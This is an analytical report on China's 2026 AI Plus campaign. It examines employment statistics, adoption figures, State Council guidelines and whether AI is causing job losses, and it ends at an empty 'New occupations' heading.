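# China's national campaign to spread AI through the economy and its effects on jobs in 2026

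## China's labour market before and during the AI campaign

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out a programme called AI Plus to bring artificial intelligence into all main sectors of the economy and society. At the end of that year China had about 725 million people in work and a falling population, and young people in cities were several times as likely to be unemployed as people of their parents' generation. During 2026 workers in several occupations blamed AI for lost jobs or lower pay, and officials began to draft employment measures to accompany the spread of AI. It is hard to establish how far AI is responsible, partly because China's best-known labour statistics were not designed to measure its effect on jobs.

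*His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026) links the programme to changes in working life. The Associated Press released the report on 23 August 2026, and Fortune carried it a day later. It covers programmers, translators, script writers and the makers of short video dramas, and more briefly parcel sorting and food delivery, where robots are starting to appear. The reporters interviewed a few workers, including a programmer who had lost his job, along with analysts and academics. They also cited industry figures, such as an estimate by the research firm IDC that 47.5% of industrial enterprises used AI models or agents (systems that carry out a task over several steps with little supervision) in 2025, up from 9.6% a year before. The interviews show that some workers have been affected, but they cannot establish how common such cases are. The report gives no count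 of layoffs beyond a remark that Chinese technology giants have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, "partly due to AI".

### What the official figures measure

China's population fell by 3.39 million in 2025, to 1.405 billion, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). People aged 60 or over made up 23% of the population. A shrinking workforce should eventually make jobs easier to find, and one academic told Chan and Fu that automation could partly make up for the missing workers. But this long-term shift does little to help people looking for a first job in 2026. The year's graduates numbered a record 12.7 million, according to the Indian news site CGKhabar's *चीन में युवा बेरोजगारी की दर घटी* (2026), though this figure does not come from an official release.

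Officials most often quote the surveyed urban unemployment rate, which the statistics bureau takes from a household survey in towns and cities. It averaged 5.2% in the first eight months of 2026, according to *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (闫, 2026), which reported from an official press conference in October. It also averaged 5.2% over the first ten months, the same as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). The government's target for the year is around 5.5%. The first full year of AI Plus has had no visible effect on this measure.

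Unemployment varies greatly by age. The table below combines the August release, as reported by Cheng (2026) in *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* for the business magazine Caixin, with the September figures from 华商网's *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026) and the October figures from 钛媒体's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). The rates for separate age groups exclude students.

| Surveyed urban unemployment, 2026 (%) | July | August | September | October |
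|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 16–24 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| 25–29 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| 30–59 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The August youth unemployment rate equalled the highest since the bureau adopted its current method in 2024. Much of the summer rise is seasonal. Xiao Ning, who heads the bureau's population and employment department, attributed it to graduates entering the market and said the increase was smaller than in the previous year. The influx of graduates explains less of the unemployment among people in their late twenties, most of whom finished their studies some time ago. Their rate had reached a record 7.7% in the spring. Jing Daily's *Unemployment spikes for key Chinese age group as AI use spreads* attributed this to both automation and the conflict in the Middle East, though the rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

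The second figure that officials like to cite is the number of new urban jobs, which reached 10.52 million in the first nine months of 2026, or 87.7% of the annual target. The National Bureau of Statistics (2026) defines it, in a note to the Chinese text of its communiqué, as people newly hired in urban areas minus natural attrition, chiefly retirements and deaths. The count does not fall when a firm dismisses someone, and it can rise when that person finds another job, so it does not measure growth in employment. In 2025 the official total was 12.67 million new jobs, but the number of people working in towns and cities grew by only 1.90 million, according to the bureau's annual series as reproduced in TrendForce's *China* (2026). TrendForce's matching national series shows that total employment fell by 9.35 million, so rural employment must have fallen by about 11 million. Ageing villages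 and migration to cities are much more likely causes of that fall than AI.

A third difficulty is that "employed" covers many kinds of work. Flexible employment, the official term for work without a standard labour contract, includes shopkeepers, part-timers and freelancers as well as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers. The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security puts the total at more than 200 million, and ISSA's *China* (2026) repeats that figure. Chinascope's *China’s Flexible Employment Workforce Expected to Reach 320 Million* gives a much larger one, 320 million, or 44% of the workforce. The blogger 李志德 traced the larger figure to a research centre's forecast for 2026 and noted that the official 200 million dates from around 2021, so the two cannot be read as a trend. A narrower group, workers in "new forms of employment" such as platform delivery and ride-hailing, numbers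 84 million, of whom more than 10 million deliver food, according to the Xinhua report *给外卖骑手交社保，进展如何* (张 and 张, 2026).

All of these people count as employed. If an office worker loses a salaried job and starts delivering meals the following week, the unemployment rate does not change, though the worker may have lost their social insurance, much of their income and any use for their training. The rate also leaves out people who give up looking for work, because surveys count only job seekers as unemployed, and migrants who return to villages outside the urban survey.

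The size of China's urban labour force also makes smaller job losses hard to see in the unemployment rate. About 475 million people work in urban areas and unemployment is near 5%, so the urban labour force is roughly 500 million, and a tenth of a percentage point is half a million people. The loss of the tens of thousands of technology company jobs that Chan and Fu mention would be too small to show in the rate, even if AI caused all of it and nobody found other work. A stable headline rate is therefore good evidence against mass unemployment but very weak evidence about employment among programmers or translators.

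### Four ways AI can affect a worker

The most obvious effect of AI on jobs is dismissal, as when a company installs a chatbot and ends the contracts of its telephone staff. This is displacement in the strict sense, the loss of existing jobs because machines or software take over the work. Such dismissals produce documents and sometimes court cases.

A hiring freeze, in which a firm cuts recruitment but keeps its current employees, is less visible than layoffs. For example, a games studio might keep its ten illustrators but stop hiring junior ones. Evidence of a freeze appears in job advertisements and in the ages of staff. The people who lose out usually do not know which firm would have hired them.

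AI can also lower pay for work that people still do. An agency that once paid a freelancer to translate a manual now offers half as much, arguing that software can produce a first draft. Official wage data are too coarse to show this. In 2025 average pay at larger companies rose by 5.0% for professional and technical staff and by 1.9% for clerical staff, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. The slow growth in clerical pay is consistent with an effect from AI, but the rise for professionals, who include programmers, engineers and many others, is not. Neither average includes freelancers' rates.

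A worker's tasks may change while the job and the pay stay the same. For example, an accountant who used to enter invoices now checks entries made by a program. Some people find such work better and some find it worse. Jobs are lost only if the employer later concludes that three people checking entries can do the work of five people entering them.

The hiring freeze is the easiest of these to underestimate. Suppose a software contractor has 100 employees, and every year 15% of them resign or retire and the owner replaces them. Then she buys coding agents, finds that the team can handle its orders with fewer people, and stops recruiting. The firm has 85 employees after one year, about 72 after two, and about 61 after three. It has shed almost two fifths of its workforce without a layoff, so nobody has a dismissal to contest. Had she kept replacing leavers, she would have hired 15 people a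 year, or 45 over the period, many of them probably straight from university. Those 45 are now looking elsewhere, and they appear in the statistics as unemployed graduates or as employed delivery riders.

A firm that freezes hiring after buying AI software can have the same headcount over time as one that freezes hiring to save money because its largest client, a property developer, has stopped ordering. An outside observer could not tell the two apart, and in 2026 Chinese firms had many reasons to freeze hiring that were unrelated to AI.

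### Other reasons for weak hiring

The property slump is the largest of them. Property investment fell by 21.6% in the first ten months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and total fixed investment fell by 8.1%, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China's economy falters as factory output, retail sales undershoot expectations* (2026). The slump also hurts the architects, advertising agencies and software suppliers that work for developers, and falling home prices have made families poorer. In December 2025, second-hand homes cost less than a year earlier in all 70 cities the bureau tracks.

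Poorer families spend less, and retail sales in October 2026 were only 0.4% higher than a year earlier, even though the month included a seven-day holiday and the start of the country's biggest shopping festival. The statistics bureau acknowledged that domestic demand was "still insufficient" and that some enterprises were in difficulty, as People's Daily Online's *China's economy remains broadly stable in October* (2026) reported. Chan and Fu note that people spend less partly because they fear for their jobs, so worry about AI could reduce spending and, in turn, hiring in shops and restaurants that have no use for the technology.

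Trade friction is a poor explanation for weak hiring across China, although tariffs may well explain why a particular factory with American customers stopped hiring. In *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*, Li (2026) named rising protectionism and technological disruption as the background to the employment policies that the human resources ministry announced in January 2026. A spokesman for the National Bureau of Statistics (2025) acknowledged that high tariffs had reduced trade with the United States in 2025, but exports to all countries still grew by 6.2% in the first ten months of that year. Exports boomed in 2026, largely because the rest of the world was buying equipment for AI.

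The boom also means that AI supports some Chinese jobs, though perhaps not very many, while it threatens others. High-end and intelligent manufacturing supplied more than half of the growth in industrial output in the first ten months of 2026. But *10月失业率降到5.1%，就业大局稳住了* (张, 2026), published in the Beijing News, explains that growth in high-tech industry creates less employment, and passes less of its income on to workers, than the same amount of growth in property or services. The shift towards high-tech industry would therefore hold back hiring even if no employer replaced workers with software.

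To isolate AI's effect, researchers therefore have to look below the national totals. They usually compare occupations with high and low AI exposure (a score for how much of the work current AI could do or speed up) over the same months, assuming that the general slowdown affects both equally. That assumption is reasonable but may not hold. A property crash puts draughtsmen and estate agents out of work along with bricklayers, and AI can do much of a draughtsman's work.

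### What a State Council document can and cannot do

The AI campaign and the government's response on jobs rest largely on policy documents rather than legislation. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council can issue administrative regulations, which also bind companies and can carry penalties. The State Council launched the AI Plus campaign through Opinions, a type of document that directs officials and sets priorities but is neither a law nor a regulation and has no penalties of its own. The guidelines on AI and employment that the State Council's General Office published on 23 October 2026 are also Opinions.

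Opinions still matter a great deal inside the government, where ministries and provinces are expected to respond with their own plans and may fund them. But a company does not break the law by ignoring an opinion, and a worker who challenges a dismissal has to rely on statutes such as the Labour Contract Law. Firms will readily follow an opinion that brings them subsidies and customers for adopting AI. If following it would burden them, for instance because they would have to warn employees early that their jobs may go, much depends on how hard local officials press.

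## The AI Plus programme: goals, targets and means

AI Plus is based on document 11 of 2025, the State Council's policy opinions titled *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The State Council, China's cabinet, completed them on 21 August 2025 and published them on 26 August. It addressed them to provincial governments and central ministries, and told the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, to coordinate the work.

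### Six areas and eight supports

The State Council wants AI used in science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. In science, it asks researchers to build large scientific models and shared datasets, and to find new methods for philosophy and the social sciences. In industry, it wants manufacturers to use AI in design, testing, production, service and operations, and farmers to get smart machinery, drones and robots. Industry also includes services, where officials should promote AI agents and smart devices in eight fields: software, information, finance, business, law, transport, logistics and trade. These fields employ both programmers and couriers. Officials should also explore "new models combining unmanned and human-provided services".

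The consumption measures aim to sell people more AI products, such as digital assistants, companionship apps, connected cars and wearable devices. The livelihoods measures cover work, schooling, health and elderly care. The governance measures include city management, public tenders, policing and pollution monitoring. Under global cooperation, the State Council promises to help poorer countries build up their AI and backs the United Nations as the main forum for AI rules.

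The programme has eight supporting measures. Four aim to provide better models, more data, more computing power and more trained people. The other four cover the environment for developing applications, the open-source community, finance and law, and security. The help with applications probably matters most to ordinary employers. The State Council orders the creation of national pilot bases, where companies can try AI on real industrial problems, and asks for rules that tolerate failed experiments. It also calls for more government funding and for public bodies to use their purchasing power, but does not specify amounts.

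### What the 70% and 90% targets measure

The State Council aims for the uptake of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its goal for 2035, which has no numerical measure, is for China to have fully entered a new stage as an "intelligent" economy and society.

The State Council did not define these percentages. It does not give the denominator, which could be people, households, companies or devices in use. The English translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, which could be read as separate measures, but the Chinese text uses the same term for both. That term, 应用普及率, means roughly the extent to which something has come into common use. The Chinese list of things to count also ends with 等, "and so on", so devices and agents are only examples.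 Another passage lists the devices as connected vehicles, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables.

Analysts have interpreted the targets in different ways. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* takes the 70% to mean 70% of people in China. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, treats the later target as a share of the economy and predicts failure. The policy text does not clearly support either reading.

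If the 70% target counts people, China is well on the way to meeting it. More than 700 million people, over half the population, used generative AI by mid-2026, according to People's Daily's *人工智能赋能千行百业* (2026). About 280 million more would bring the share to 70%. Users of generative AI are not quite the same group as users of smart devices and agents, but a new phone with a built-in assistant would presumably count. Manufacturers shipped more than 100 million AI phones, computers and other smart devices in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

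The target of 70% by 2027 looks very hard to reach if it counts companies, because the latest official figure for larger manufacturers using any AI is only "more than 30%". But if phone sales count, the government could announce success without any workplace changing. The targets are therefore almost useless for forecasting the effect on jobs.

### The reasons for the campaign

Productivity is the reason officials give most openly. The State Council begins by promising "revolutionary leaps for productive forces", and by 2030 it wants the intelligent economy to be a major source of growth. Chen Changsheng, who helped draft the government's annual work report of March 2026, gave a similar reason for the report's new phrase "smart economy", saying in remarks carried by the World Internet Conference (2026) that the aim was to "seize the opportunities presented by AI development". Late in 2026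 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued further Opinions on "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth led by technology. Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026) reported that these again give AI Plus a prominent place.

The Opinions of 2025 do not acknowledge that growth has slowed. Analysts infer, reasonably given the weak economy, that the slowdown helped motivate the plan. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, for instance, treats the plan as a remedy for domestic problems, though one that may not work.

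The ageing workforce is partly an official reason for the programme. The State Council asks for AI in "positions subject to labor shortages and high-risk environments" and in care of the elderly, but does not mention that the workforce is shrinking. DGA Group's *China’s AI Plus Plan Highlights Role of Government in Supporting Private Sector* (2025) argues that Beijing sees AI as critical to offsetting labour shortages. The planners' later choice of tasks fits this view. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that priority would go to work that is dangerous, dirty, tiring, tedious or difficult, according to Economic Information Daily's *从“用得上”到“用得好”* (2026). The NDRC's examples are mining, work at height and disaster relief. Employers struggle to recruit for some of these jobs, and few people would object to machines doing them.

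In the Opinions, the State Council calls AI an international public good and does not mention rivalry with the United States. Chan and Fu claim that China wants an edge over America, and Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* also interprets the document as a plan to compete abroad. The state press, however, often compares China with America. Li Shupin, a researcher at an institute for the electronics and information industry, told Economic Daily that the American approach relies too heavily on a few leading companies, whereas China improves its technology by using it throughout industry.

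### What the 2025 Opinions say about employment

The State Council discusses employment in three sentences, in the part on livelihoods. It first asks officials to "actively exploit AI's role in creating new jobs" and in improving existing ones, to explore ways for people and machines to work together, and to apply agents where workers are scarce or in danger. It then backs training in AI skills to help people start businesses or find new work. Only the third sentence concerns harm. In CSET's translation, officials should "strengthen the application of AI in employment risk assessment" and steer innovation towards areas with "high job creation potential" to "mitigate employment impacts".

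CSET's translation of that third sentence is doubtful. In it, officials would use AI to assess risks to employment. The Chinese phrase, 加强人工智能应用就业风险评估, more naturally means that they should assess the risks that uses of AI pose to employment. The State Council's October 2026 guidelines support this reading, because they call for a mechanism to assess those risks.

On either reading, the instruction lacks specifics. The State Council set no deadline and no target for the number of jobs to create or protect, and it named no ministry to do the assessment. Local officials who have to show results under AI Plus have a percentage target for the spread of AI agents but no comparable target for employment.

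### From the five-year plan to a single refinery

Local governments tried out combinations of AI and industry for almost a decade before the national programme, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*. The policy rose in rank in 2025 and 2026. The Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, as quoted in 新华网's *实体经济和数字经济深度融合发展报告（2025）* (2025), called for faster innovation in AI and a more efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. The outline of the plan names AI Plus. In the passage, quoted by People's Daily, the government undertakes to "deepen and expand" the programme, use it to raise the capacity of the economy and of government, and bring about far-reaching changes in how people produce things.

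Ministries then wrote plans for their own sectors, including manufacturing, energy and software. Eight ministries and agencies issued the manufacturing plan in January 2026, available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (2026). Its goals include 1,000 high-quality industrial agents by 2027, according to IDC, which forecasts that industrial companies will spend nearly 90 billion yuan on AI in 2028. The energy plan, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions*, covers using AI to predict equipment faults and to replace dangerous or labour-intensive tasks in coal mines and on offshore oil rigs.

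The central government also pays for facilities and investment. It has opened more than 30 of the national pilot bases, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). One of them, in the eastern city of Jinan, is developing software for industrial design, production control and management. It plans to set up 20 demonstration uses that other companies can copy. In April 2025, four months before the Opinions, state television reporters 王 and 王 described a new national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $9 billion.

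Provinces had started early as well. In April 2025 a Guangdong provincial office for AI and robotics published a list of 30 kinds of use in manufacturing, education, medicine and safety, and asked departments to find companies willing to provide test sites. One suggested use was helping chip designers write the code that describes their circuits, which is skilled work. Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, came later and followed the national text closely. The city government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the 90% target for 2030 almost word for word. It also adds a figure that the city can actually check, which is core AI industries worth more than 250 billion yuan.

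Shanghai's measures for recruitment and staffing agencies show what such policies offer an individual company. The Shanghai Municipal Human Resources and Social Security Bureau (2025) issued the eleven measures on 28 September 2025, five weeks after the State Council completed the Opinions, and presented them as a way of carrying out AI Plus.

An agency that develops or applies AI can apply for money from the city's fund for developing the service sector. It also gets preference when it applies for three kinds of voucher. Computing vouchers help with the cost of processing power, model vouchers with the cost of using an AI model, and corpus vouchers with the cost of data for training one. The city will choose agencies to serve as examples and encourage them to supply simple software to smaller ones, so that these need not build their own. Agencies may also qualify for help with exhibition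 fees, subsidies for taking on trainees, and support with housing and schooling for the specialists they recruit. Each measure lists the departments responsible for it.

The bureau, which is responsible for employment in China's largest city, set no quota of agencies that must adopt AI and no penalty for those that do not. It did not publish subsidy amounts, which depend on the separate rules for each fund and voucher. It asks agencies to use AI to match job seekers with vacancies, and it offers their staff digital training. Its subsidies for automation at these agencies carry no condition about jobs. It also made no provision for recruiters whose main task is reading applications, which is much of what matching software does.

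At a large state-owned company the push can go much further. 新华网's *AI应用加速渗透三大产业 场景与规模优势显现* (2026) quotes Zhao Xuelei, a manager at Sinopec's engineering arm, as saying that AI has reached more than 70% of "business scenarios" at the company's Zhenhai refinery in Zhejiang province. The refinery is one of the first 15 factories in the country to hold the government's top rating for smart manufacturing. Sinopec's engineering arm has also automated the design of buildings, and in 2025 it moved on to pipe layout, which Zhao describes as the most labour-intensive part of design. This is a much clearer warning for draughtsmen than the 70% figure, which measures how many activities involve AI but not how many people each one still needs.

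### How far adoption has gone

Three figures for the use of AI in Chinese industry appear to contradict one another. According to IDC, 47.5% of industrial enterprises used large models or agents in 2025. Officials say that "more than 30%" of larger manufacturers use AI. The NDRC says that AI "penetration" in key industries has passed 80%.

The official 30% figure has the clearest definition. It is the share of manufacturers with annual main-business revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) that had adopted AI technologies by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Li Lecheng, the minister for industry, had used the figure in March (China Daily, 2026). "AI technologies" is a broad category that would include cameras that check car doors for scratches, which factories had long before chatbots. The main uses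 that the NDRC cites in smart factories are quality inspection, production monitoring and fault diagnosis, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

IDC's figure is higher even though its category is narrower, covering only large models and agents. The gap widens when the official statistics are broken down. According to Economic Daily, only 10.6% of the larger manufacturers were using large models to change how they do business by the end of September 2026. That is about a third of the share using any AI, and less than a quarter of IDC's share for the year before.

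Differences in who answered and what they counted probably explain most of this. Chan and Fu describe the 47.5% as the share of enterprises "saying they use" the technology, so the figure is self-reported. A market research firm is likely to hear more from companies that already buy a lot of software. A company may also report that it uses a large model because an engineer asks a chatbot to summarise a manual, which hardly changes how it does business. IDC's more detailed numbers, in China Daily's *AI powering China's industrial evolution*, also call for caution, because the share of enterprises using these tools in several areas of their operations rose from 1.7% to 35% in a single year. Factories rarely rebuild several departments that fast, though they can easily give them all access to the same assistant.

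The 80% figure is the least informative of the three. Wang Ruomeng's agency calls it the "overall penetration rate" in key industries, but neither the Xinhua report nor the one in People's Daily explains what it is a percentage of. People's Daily reports it alongside the fact that 20 industries, including steel, cars and pharmaceuticals, have set up more than 1,000 uses of AI. This suggests that the figure is based on a count of industries or activities that AI has reached, which would be very different from a count of companies. If there were ten industries with 100 companies each, and three companies in each of eight industries used AI, then AI would have "penetrated" 80% of the industries and 2.4% of the companies.

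Another official measure is the rate of AI adoption in larger manufacturers' "key scenarios", meaning important uses such as inspection or scheduling. The rate was 34.2% in the first half of 2026, according to Economic Daily. 东方财富网's *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过了1/3* (2026) reported that a National Bureau of Statistics spokesman put it at more than a third in October. Its name suggests that it counts uses rather than companies, so its closeness to the 30% figure for companies may be a coincidence.

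| Figure | What it appears to count | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | Industrial enterprises that say they use large models or agents | 2025 | Chan and Fu, from IDC |
| 35% | Industrial enterprises using them in several areas | 2025 | China Daily, from IDC |
| Over 30% | Larger manufacturers using any AI technology | End of 2025 | Xinhua |
| 10.6% | Larger manufacturers using large models to change their business | September 2026 | Economic Daily |
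| Over a third | Key uses of AI at larger manufacturers | Third quarter of 2026 | 东方财富网 |
| Over 80% | "Penetration" in key industries, with no stated denominator | November 2026 | Economic Information Daily |

Digital equipment in general is far more common than AI. By December 2025, 89.6% of major industrial firms had carried out digital upgrades, according to Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026). A factory that has replaced paper records with a database counts as upgraded even if it uses no AI.

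The 10.6% figure is probably the most useful one for questions about employment. Large models are the kind of AI that can write, translate and program, and only about one in ten larger manufacturers had put them to serious use. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, told China Daily that the models themselves are less of an obstacle than factories' strict requirements for data and reliability, the differences between their production lines, and the high cost of projects. Foreign companies have the same trouble. McKinsey, the management consultancy, found that only about 20% of industrial companies worldwide use AI at scale in their core business, according to 新华网.

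Most of these figures describe manufacturing, however, while the workers who complained about AI in 2026 were largely programmers, translators and script writers. A slow rollout in steelworks offers them little reassurance, because their clients and employers can start using a language model in an afternoon without having to adapt a production line.

### How much adoption the state caused

A subsidy changes behaviour only if the recipient would otherwise have done something else. Suppose a Shanghai staffing agency is offered a system for screening applications that costs 1 million yuan a year and would save 800,000 yuan, mostly in wages. The owner declines. If vouchers and grants cover 300,000 yuan of the annual cost, she gains 100,000 yuan a year by buying it, and the city has caused both the purchase and any job losses that follow. A larger competitor that would save 1.5 million yuan with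 the same system would buy it without help, but it claims the 300,000 yuan too. The city records both purchases as successes of AI Plus, although the subsidy caused only the first.

National figures cannot separate the two kinds of company, but their timing gives some indication of the programme's effect. IDC's share jumped from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, and the State Council released the Opinions only in the last week of August 2025, so the document probably explains only a small part of the jump. Officials put the share of larger manufacturers using AI at "more than 30%" at the end of 2025, and Global Times reported that an industry ministry official gave the same figure in December 2026. Because the figure is imprecise, the share could have risen by several points in between, but there is no evidence here that adoption rose sharply in the programme's first full year.

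The state may still be partly responsible, because its encouragement began before the Opinions, with Guangdong's list, the national fund and years of local experiments. But there were other causes in the same period. Yanze Du, a research manager at IDC, told Chan and Fu that China's open-source models had encouraged industrial uses of AI. Companies can download such models without paying a licence fee. Competition also matters. The carmaker BYD uses AI from battery research to manufacturing to bring cars to market sooner, according to China Daily, and it would have had that reason under any government policy.

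Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, gives the state some of the credit for the speed of adoption. She told Chan and Fu that China is distinctive because "the government is really into diffusing AI across the economy", so AI may enter different fields sooner than in other countries. She is much more sceptical that the government directs the process. In *China's AI Landscape*, she examined more than 6,000 entries in the official register of generative AI models, which developers must join before offering a model to the public. She concluded that the industry is "a free-for-all, not a central plan".

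These views are compatible, since a government can speed up a technology's spread without choosing who builds it or what they build. But the register is better evidence about the supply of AI than about its use, because it can show that thousands of developers decided for themselves what to build but not why a factory or a translation agency bought their products.

Other analysts disagree about how much the programme can add. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan cites tight local government budgets, falling private investment and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work as reasons for doubt. He also gives a reason it could work, which he calls "policy as permission". This makes sense in a system where officials and the managers of state companies can suffer for a failed experiment. Once the State Council has asked for AI everywhere and told them to tolerate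 mistakes, trying it becomes the safer choice, even without extra funding. DGA Group points to more forceful pilot schemes in Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen that mandate public purchases of AI. Transformer warns that local governments may waste money by copying one another and funding too many similar projects.

The state's share in adoption therefore probably varies widely by type of work. It should be large in refineries, mines and public offices, where the government owns the organisation or pays for the equipment. It may also be large for delivery robots, because they need access to streets and buildings, and the State Council has asked cities to plan and build with smart devices in mind. It is likely to be small in translation and programming, because an agency that replaces a freelancer with a cheap language model saves money immediately and does not need a voucher. AI Plus may affect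 such employers mainly by changing the models available to them, through public spending on computing power, data and research.

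## What officials say about AI and jobs, and the new jobs they cite

For much of 2026, Chinese officials publicly emphasized their hopes that the spread of AI will make up for a shrinking workforce and create more jobs than it removes. They did not deny that it could also eliminate jobs, and in January the human resources ministry promised a policy on the subject. The first hope is reasonable for the 2030s and 2040s but offers little to people looking for work now. To support the second, officials mostly cite lists of new occupations and growth rates for job advertisements, neither of which is a count of jobs.

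### From January's promise to October's guidelines

The ministry announced on 27 January that it would issue an official document on AI's impact on employment, according to Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document* linked this promise to the request in the 2025 AI Plus Opinions for assessments of employment risk. By early February the minister, Wang Xiaoping, had also promised a system to monitor AI's effects on jobs, warn of trouble early and respond to it, according to Xinhua's *AI reshaping China's workforce* (2026). Liu Qingfeng, chief executive of the AI company iFLYTEK, had proposed such a system during the legislature's 2025 session, along with special unemployment insurance and a grace period of 6 to 12 months for layoffs, according to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*.

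Officials sounded most hopeful in March, when the legislature met. In the government work report on 5 March, Premier Li Qiang promised that the government would adapt better to AI to promote employment and entrepreneurship. Two days later Wang told reporters that her ministry was studying how AI could do more to create jobs and improve existing ones (Cheng, 2026, *China to leverage AI in push to boost job creation, upgrade*). She also promised more help for labour-intensive industries such as construction and catering.

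Shujing He, a senior analyst at the consultancy Plenum, told Reuters that for now spreading AI "appears to be a higher policy priority than pre-emptively addressing potential job displacement" (carried by DealStreetAsia as *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs, rejuvenate economy*). She added that by stressing job creation, policymakers left themselves room to respond later if AI proved more disruptive. Her reading fits the order of events. By March, AI Plus had numerical targets and an agency to coordinate it, while officials had promised the employment document but not yet issued it. During the same session, two executives of state-owned companies, which are known for secure jobs, said on state television that they expected AI to bring huge restructuring to their own organisations.

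On 17 June, the State Council published a five-year employment plan, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (document 16 of 2026). Early in the plan, it repeats the hopeful view of AI and tells officials to carry out AI Plus, encourage AI-based start-ups, explore ways for people and machines to work together, and help AI create more jobs. Near the end, it orders research into how AI affects employment and an early-warning system for the risks AI applications pose to jobs. Local governments with the means may also set up reserve funds for employment emergencies.

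A more general instruction could matter more than either. Officials must assess how major policies and projects will affect employment, be cautious about policies that would clearly reduce it, and treat the number of jobs as an "important reference" when considering investment projects. A large subsidised automation project would seem to be covered. But the instruction doesn't require officials to reject projects that cut jobs, and the State Council set no target for how many jobs AI should create or officials should protect. It told the human resources ministry and the NDRC, which also coordinates AI Plus, to monitor the plan.

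The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan* interpreted the order to track AI's effects as a quiet admission that winning the AI race could put many people out of work. That is fair, although Wang had implied as much in February, before the cabinet issued the order in June. In *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan* (Huang, 2026), Nie Riming, deputy director of the Shanghai Institute of Finance and Law, called the measures comprehensive but said that "employment is ultimately a growth issue". If he is right, reviving demand would help workers more than any warning system would.

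On 10 October Li Zhong, a vice minister of human resources, announced an initiative to promote employment in response to AI. He spoke of actively addressing the technology's impact and developing it responsibly, 闫 reported. The guidelines followed on 23 October, almost nine months after the ministry's promise. In them, the State Council's General Office asked local governments to be careful about how fast AI enters labour-intensive industries. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026), a survey of Chinese economists' views, describes this as the first unequivocal call for slower adoption from such an authoritative body. It also notes that policy still strongly favours spreading AI.

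### Machines in place of retiring workers

Few people dispute that China is ageing. About 300 million people will retire in the next decade, according to DealStreetAsia. Chan and Fu cite a projection that by 2050 China will have fewer than two working-age adults for each retiree, against more than 2.5 in the United States. The argument that AI can make up for these retirements assumes that the economy will still need the work these people do now, and that AI can do a good part of it. If all this is true, machines will take over jobs that nobody is left to fill, and productivity will rise without anyone being worse off.

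The conclusion also holds only if AI fills the jobs of people who leave rather than those of people who stay, a condition officials rarely state. Employers choose what to automate based on cost and have no particular reason to wait for someone to retire.

In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025), Cai Fang, a prominent labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, attributes China's earlier automation to rising labour costs. The working-age population peaked in 2013, and average real wages rose by 128% between 2006 and 2021, compared with 57% worldwide. Factories bought robots because workers had become scarce and expensive. In 2023 China installed 276,000 of the world's 541,000 new industrial robots. Cai worries that if AI is cheap and capable enough, firms will keep using it to save labour even after shortages ease, and the shock to employment could last a long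 time.

Young people in 2026 are already in a similar position. Retirements will happen over decades, but in October more than one in six 16- to 24-year-olds in the urban labour force, excluding students, had no job.

Skills are a further difficulty. Nie described highly educated young people and middle-aged workers with little schooling as the most pressing problems in the labour market. He told Huang that graduates make up about 70% of unemployed young people and that workers laid off in their fifties often stay unemployed for a long time. Language models do best at the office work that graduates trained for, and few graduates trained for the work an ageing society needs more people to do, such as looking after the elderly.

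Suppose a care home in Shenyang, in the north-east, cannot replace a retired attendant. In the same month, a translation agency in Chengdu, in the south-west, decides not to hire a graduate because a language model now writes its first drafts. The vacancy and the job seeker roughly cancel out in national statistics, but the care home is still short of staff, and the graduate is still unemployed unless she retrains, moves across the country and accepts an attendant's pay. The household registration system, which ties many public services to a person's home district, makes such moves harder, especially for parents. Cai wants to reform it partly for this reason, and the State Council promised in the June plan to remove such barriers gradually.

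The premise about demand is also questionable. Some economists in Farquharson's survey fear that ageing will encourage firms to automate while limiting demand for services. People tend to buy less after they retire, so the economy may not need to replace every worker who does.

The argument is strongest for mines, farms and care homes, where employers already struggle to recruit, and weak for translation and programming, which young people still want to enter.

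### New occupations

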